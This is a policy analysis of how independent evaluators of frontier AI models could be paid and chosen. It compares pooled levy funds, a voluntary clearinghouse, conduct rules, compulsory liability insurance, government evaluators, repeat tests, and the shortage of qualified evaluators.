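The American audit laws and the European code both leave the choice of auditor to the developer. Researchers, insurers and officials have proposed other arrangements, which differ mainly in who pays the evaluator and who picks it.

| Proposal | Who pays? | Who picks the evaluator? | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory pooled fund | All covered developers, through a levy | Fund administrator | The new audit system in Gujarat |
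| Voluntary clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Clearinghouse | Cleaner Gujarat plants hiring stricter auditors |
| Conduct rules | The developer under evaluation | The same developer | The old audit system in Gujarat |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, out of the developer's premium | Insurer | Insurance of nuclear power plants |
| Government evaluator | Taxpayers | Government | State insurance regulators' own grades for private loans |
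| Repeat tests | A reserve outside the developer's control | Someone other than the developer and the first evaluator | The Gujarat back-checks |

### A compulsory fund that assigns the work

Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make AI companies pay into a pooled fund, which would hire the independent verification organizations (IVOs). One body would license the IVOs and review their work. A fund administrator within that body would collect the money, assign each evaluation and pay for it. The administrator would have its own governors, and neither AI companies nor IVOs could help govern it. Two of the paper's four authors work for Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation company, so they have some interest in a fund that would guarantee work for evaluators.

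Suppose a developer plans to release a new model. The administrator estimates the work based on how much the model differs from the last one, what access the evaluators will need and how complex the assessment is, then sets a fee of, say, $5 million. The developer pays in advance, and the administrator can take legal action if it refuses. Most of the money goes to evaluations. The rest goes to a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents, grants for new evaluators and shared methods, public reporting, and administration.

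The administrator then invites IVOs to bid by submitting a plan of what they will test and how. Three apply, and an allocation committee rejects one because it could not protect the model from theft. The other two are qualified and ask for $3 million and $3.4 million. The committee may pick the more expensive one if earlier reviews rated its work more highly. The developer can object if it can document a missing qualification or a conflict of interest, such as the IVO's director owning shares in a competitor, but it cannot object because the IVO is strict.

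The independent verification organization (IVO) gets $1 million when it finishes collecting data, $1 million when it delivers evidence that others can inspect, and $1.4 million when it submits its final assessment. Before paying, the administrator checks only that certified staff did the work and that they followed the plan or justified any changes. It never sees the findings, which go to the developer and the licensing body, and to a regulator or court where necessary. The licensing body later reviews a random sample of evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and any that drew credible complaints. If a conclusion lacks support, the IVO must redo the analysis at its own expense, and an IVO with serious or repeated faults can't get new work.

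This would remove evaluators' main reason to be lenient, because a developer that disliked a report would have no say in who got the next assignment. The developer could still try to withhold information, so Kalkar and colleagues would add an arbitrator to make binding decisions on access disputes. They would also let an IVO report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding documents.

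Kalkar and colleagues cite two American precedents for the levy. Public companies have to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees their auditors, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that support the government's review of their clinical trials. Both show that Congress can make an industry pay for its own oversight, but neither is a close match. The accounting levy pays for inspecting the auditors, while each company still hires and pays its own auditor. The drug fees go to the agency that approves the drugs, and Congress has to renew them every five years, after the agency has negotiated its review targets with the industry. A compulsory fee stops one company from threatening to leave, but a permanent levy would be safer because companies can still bargain together each time the law expires.

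An evaluator paid by milestone could also follow its plan exactly and still do careless work. Kalkar and colleagues rule out paying more for finding more failures, which would reward false alarms, but their scheme would be compatible with a bonus for results that match a repeat test, as in Gujarat.

The pace of model releases is another difficulty. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months, which is probably too little time for both a tender and a thorough evaluation. The administrator could avoid this problem by assigning each developer an evaluator for a year at a time. The developer would then be something like the evaluator's client for that year, but could not dismiss it.

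The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, has raised broader objections to an industry-funded evaluation body. It argues that such a body would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies because it would have access to every developer's unreleased models. Allied governments would also hesitate to accept an American body paid for by American companies as the judge of international standards. Splitting the work among several IVOs, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, would reduce the risk of espionage, although the licensing body would still receive every full report.

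The Gujarat experiment supports assigning auditors and paying them from a central pool, but it did not test a levy. The Franken amendment never took effect after Congress left the decision to the SEC, so a law on AI would have to create an administrator, not just permit one. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in their plan do not exist yet. A smaller version could start without legislation. Tech Policy Press published a plan for a fund run by an independent nonprofit, modelled on the AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute initially managed. But developers could stop contributing to a voluntary fund. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts, has this weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

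### A clearinghouse that developers may join

In September 2026, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee AI auditors and assign them to developers. Unlike with the compulsory fund, developers would choose whether to join and pay the fees.

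Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under government oversight to a government testing agency, partly because of recent Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* reduced the weight that courts give to agencies' interpretations of the law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to remove the leaders of independent agencies. They expect neutral technical work inside the government to suffer as a result. Their proposed clearinghouse could have the same problem because it would also be federal. Spreading the testing among private firms would at least make it harder for one political appointee to change a verdict.

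An opt-in scheme is easier to pass into law than a mandatory one, and a careful developer might welcome it. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes its licensing model as opt-in, with companies joining to earn a "trusted signal" and legal clarity. In Gujarat, cleaner plants seem to have hired strict auditors for a similar reason.

The developers most worried about a bad report would stay out of a voluntary clearinghouse. Suppose a good report would bring a developer $20 million in extra sales and a bad one would cost it $60 million. A developer that sees a 10 percent chance of a bad report expects to gain $12 million by joining, while one that sees a 40 percent chance expects to lose $12 million. With these figures, any developer that puts the chance above 25 percent would refuse to join.

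Customers could change this by refusing to buy from developers that stay out. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. If government contracts raised the value of a good report from $20 million to $60 million, more developers would join, but those with more than a 50 percent chance of a bad report would still stay out.

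Voluntary fees would also make the clearinghouse dependent on developers. If four developers funded it equally and one left after a harsh report, it would lose a quarter of its income. The auditors would have nothing to fear, but the officials who assigned them might begin to favour less troublesome ones. Requiring members to commit to several years of fees would reduce this pressure, except when several memberships came up for renewal together.

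### Conduct rules for evaluators that developers pay

Many of the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose would work even if developers kept paying. Auditors would have to accept standard contract terms and disclose their financial relationships. Cooling-off periods would apply to people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over the nonprofit's standards. The PCAOB is a closer precedent for this proposal than for the pooled fund, because it also supervises auditors that their clients pay.

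They would also label each audit with one of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The labels would help with the problem of selected evidence, because a reader who sees the lowest level on a clean report knows that the developer largely decided what the auditor saw.

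Limits on evaluators' other business have the best evidence, which comes from Indian data on rating agencies that sold other services. Kalkar and colleagues propose a rule, modeled on an American one for financial auditors, that would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. As worded, the rule would not cover Accenture's business with Anthropic, because Accenture sells Claude to its own clients, not advice to Anthropic. The broader ban on significant commercial ties requested in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter would cover it.

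Conflict-of-interest rules also need to cover family ties. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, as too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator named Andy has given his shares in the developer to his sister, who still works there and offers him a job during the evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that people should step aside if they or an immediate family member hold shares in the company. That rule would exclude Andy if a sister counts as immediate family, but the job offer would need a separate rule.

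Rules can also require developers to provide things that would otherwise be favours, such as free computing credits. According to Fortune (2026), the EU's code of practice expects developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing. An evaluator has less reason to feel indebted to a developer if every developer must provide the same thing.

Conduct rules are cheap, and developers and evaluators could adopt most of them without legislation. However, they have worked poorly as the only safeguard. False passes were common under Gujarat's old system even though it had rules for auditors. Conduct rules also would not remove bias that evaluators do not notice in themselves.

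The developer would also still choose the evaluator, and in the laboratory experiment by Pensamiento and Valdés, the choice seemed to matter more than the payment. Standard contract terms could reduce the developer's influence by appointing an auditor for, say, five years, with no early dismissal and no renewal. The auditor could then write an unfavourable report without losing future audits from that developer. The developer could still pick an auditor it expected to be lenient, but could not replace one that turned out to be strict until the term ended.

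### Insurers with their own money at stake

AI Frontiers published an argument for requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance instead of letting them hire their own certifiers. The developer would pay the premium and could choose its insurer, but the insurer would decide how to assess the developer's safety, because it would have to pay the claims.

A developer can shop for a lenient insurer as it can for a lenient auditor, but an insurer that underestimates the risk has to cover the loss. Suppose a developer buys $500 million of cover and the true chance of a claim for the full amount is 2 percent a year, so the insurer should expect to pay $10 million a year on average. An insurer that puts the chance at 1 percent might win the business by charging a little over $5 million a year, but it would lose nearly $5 million a year on average. A lenient auditor that made the same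 mistake would lose nothing unless someone found out. Insurers can also benefit from lenient assessments, as life insurers did from inflated private ratings.

This incentive depends on the size of the cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that the few specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million. An insurer liable for $50 million of a $2 billion disaster would bear 2.5 percent of the loss, so it would have less reason to spend on inspection than if it bore the whole loss. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover, while Anthropic has agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds.

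Larger policies may be hard to find, because many insurers are withdrawing. According to CSIS, The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley are among the insurers that have asked to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press. Generative AI fails outright on three of the nine criteria that insurers usually apply to new risks. Insurers cannot tell how often losses will occur, how large they could get, or what their clients are doing with AI. If the law required cover that no insurer sold, insurers could stop a developer from operating, much as the rating agencies froze a market by refusing to accept liability.

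Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that every new risk starts without loss data, and that testing an AI system for weaknesses is much cheaper than testing a nuclear power plant. Nuclear insurers once estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report of the time estimated one for every 20,000. Trout worries more about how quickly AI changes, and wants insurers to keep testing models, as cyber insurers now scan their clients' systems. He works for a company that insures AI risks, but did the research before joining it.

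The nuclear comparison is more encouraging about insurers' ability to price AI risk than about their effect on safety. Trout credits insurers with much of the fall in critical incidents at American plants, but government inspectors supervised the same plants, so the insurers' contribution is hard to isolate. Reactors also changed slowly, whereas an insurer that took a year to learn how to price an AI model would find that the developer had already replaced it.

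If ordinary insurers will not sell enough cover, Trout suggests that developers form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders. Members of a mutual would pay for one another's mistakes, unlike banks that jointly owned a rating agency. As a last resort, the government could make insurers offer cover through a joint company. The nuclear industry has both kinds of insurer. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster occurs, and says regulators could require developers to issue a minimum amount. Investors would want a reliable assessment of the developer, but they would face the same free-riding problem as buyers of ordinary bonds, and someone would have to decide who pays for the assessment.

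Insurers also want to limit claims, and a good lawyer can reduce claims without reducing harm. Trout describes lawyers hired by cyber insurers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An insurer also has little reason to publish what it learns about a developer. Compulsory insurance would therefore need its own disclosure rules, or the public would learn little more than that the developer was insured.

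Insurance is not a full substitute for the other proposals either. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers struggle to cover frontier AI because they have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risks, and CSIS wants governments to license IVOs partly so that insurers can rely on them. An insurer that relied on an evaluator chosen by the developer would be misled by any leniency in the report, whereas an insurer that hired the evaluator itself would have every reason to want an accurate one.

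### Government evaluators

A government evaluator doesn't need fees from developers, and it may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that private firms don't. The two best-known examples are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

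The American centre for AI safety gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At $250,000 a year per expert, the American budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for its institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

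The American centre also shows that a government evaluator can lose its independence without taking money from developers. In April 2026 officials hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The centre stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October, Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

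Siegel Singh, who co-wrote the clearinghouse proposal, told the AP that such institutions need nonpartisan experts. Others argued that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre could gain both and still be told what not to publish. Nothing in the reporting shows that anyone has changed a finding, but the public can no longer read the centre's reports, and the economic models suggest that control of publication matters more than who pays.

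Political pressure could make a report harsher as well as milder. The Trump administration has already used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and a government in a dispute with a developer might welcome bad news about it. Governments also want their AI industries to grow. HM Treasury's announcement presented the security spending partly as a way to give investors confidence, and it included £60 million more for a state fund that invests in British AI companies. Those companies are probably not the frontier developers the institute mainly tests, so the conflict is small for now. The same package includes a state laboratory on biological threats that will use £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory will not evaluate the two companies, but accepting their help gives the government more to lose from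 a quarrel with them.

Low pay limits government evaluators too. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the body that licenses IVOs from government salary caps, political shifts and funding restrictions, possibly by placing it outside government. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to people who test models, because developers compete to hire them.

The most relevant evidence from the ratings market is mixed. In one study, state insurance regulators graded private loans lower than the rating agencies had, though this may be largely because insurers chose the agencies that gave the highest ratings. The regulators withdrew the study after an agency criticised it. A government evaluator may therefore be stricter than one paid by the company it evaluates, but still back down when its findings are unpopular.

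Some government work is less exposed to such pressure because it requires little judgment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American centre's parent, has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Developers therefore cannot train models to pass the test, and every model faces the same data. But developers submit models voluntarily, so the programme has the same problem as the clearinghouse.

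### Repeat tests and several evaluators

Each of these payers could still get a wrong verdict, and repeat tests could show how often that happens. The reserve proposed by Kalkar and colleagues would pay for these tests, and neither the contributing companies nor the original evaluator could veto one. A second team would use the evidence package that the first team had to deliver. The second team would also need the same version of the model, so the developer would have to keep a copy after replacing it.

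Repeat tests deter leniency even if they cover only a sample of evaluations. Suppose the administrator repeats one evaluation in five, and a repeat exposes a softened verdict half the time. An evaluator then has a 10 percent chance of exposure if it softens one verdict and a 65 percent chance if it softens ten.

When a verdict depends on judgment, several evaluators could study the same model separately. This helps more if they make different mistakes. In the table's hypothetical example, a single evaluator misses a serious problem 40 percent of the time. In the last column, half of those misses happen because nobody in the field yet tests for that kind of problem.

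| Evaluators | Chance that all miss it, if their errors are independent | Chance that all miss it, if half of the misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6% | 21% |
| 4 | 3% | 20% |

A second evaluator is worth having in either case. If the evaluators share errors, a third and fourth add very little, and the money would be better spent on an evaluator with a different method.

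All the reports also have to come out together, whatever they conclude, or extra evaluators would only make rating shopping easier. Simultaneous publication would also keep evaluators from following the majority, provided they could not see each other's drafts. Evaluators will sometimes disagree for good reasons, and a developer could use the disagreement to dismiss the harshest report. Requiring each evaluator to publish its evidence, as far as confidentiality allows, would let readers see why they differed.

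Two teams can get the same result on a repeated test and both be wrong. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a check from forensic science, in which laboratories receive simulated cases without knowing which cases are simulated. An AI version could use a model with a planted flaw, so that the right answer is known, as it otherwise isn't in AI evaluation. It would take about 15 planted flaws to distinguish an evaluator that finds 80 percent of them from one that finds half. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so a high score would show only that an evaluator is competent at the kinds of problem the testers thought of. A low score would be more informative, and the administrator could use it to decide who gets the next assignment.

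### Too few qualified evaluators

All six proposals need people who can evaluate frontier models, and there are not many. Apollo Research assigned six people for four months to one set of questions at OpenAI. Covering four such subjects at five developers twice a year would take 80 people working full time, and giving every subject a second evaluator would take 160. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At $1 million per person, including computing, the larger team would cost $160 million a year, less than half the yearly average that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest in embedded evaluation and related work.

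The article in Fortune argues that the problem is the lack of a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation, not a lack of talent. It points out that METR, Apollo, the biosecurity group SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and large audit firms already have much of the expertise. Kalkar and colleagues think more is missing, because evaluators who understand models may know little about the hospitals or schools where people use them, and nobody has yet set criteria for certifying AI evaluators. The two views partly concern different jobs, since existing groups with a stable income could probably cover a few frontier developers, but not every product built on those developers' models.

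The shortage would weaken each proposal. A fund administrator with only one qualified bidder would have no choice of evaluator and could not credibly threaten to suspend that bidder. Long cooling-off periods would reduce the number of candidates further. Insurers would compete with the pooled fund for the same staff, and both would offer higher pay than governments. Repeat tests would increase the demand for evaluators.

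Some of these costs can be reduced. Brundage and colleagues would automate audit procedures wherever feasible, which would make repeating a test cheaper, and let specialist groups work together when none has all the necessary skills. Kalkar and colleagues would license evaluators for specific kinds of work and use part of the fund to train newcomers. New evaluators could be too generous, because the rating agencies that entered the market after 2008 gave higher ratings than the established ones. But those agencies were competing for issuers, and an evaluator assigned work by an administrator could not win more of it by being generous. It would therefore be safer to change who assigns evaluations before encouraging many new firms to enter.
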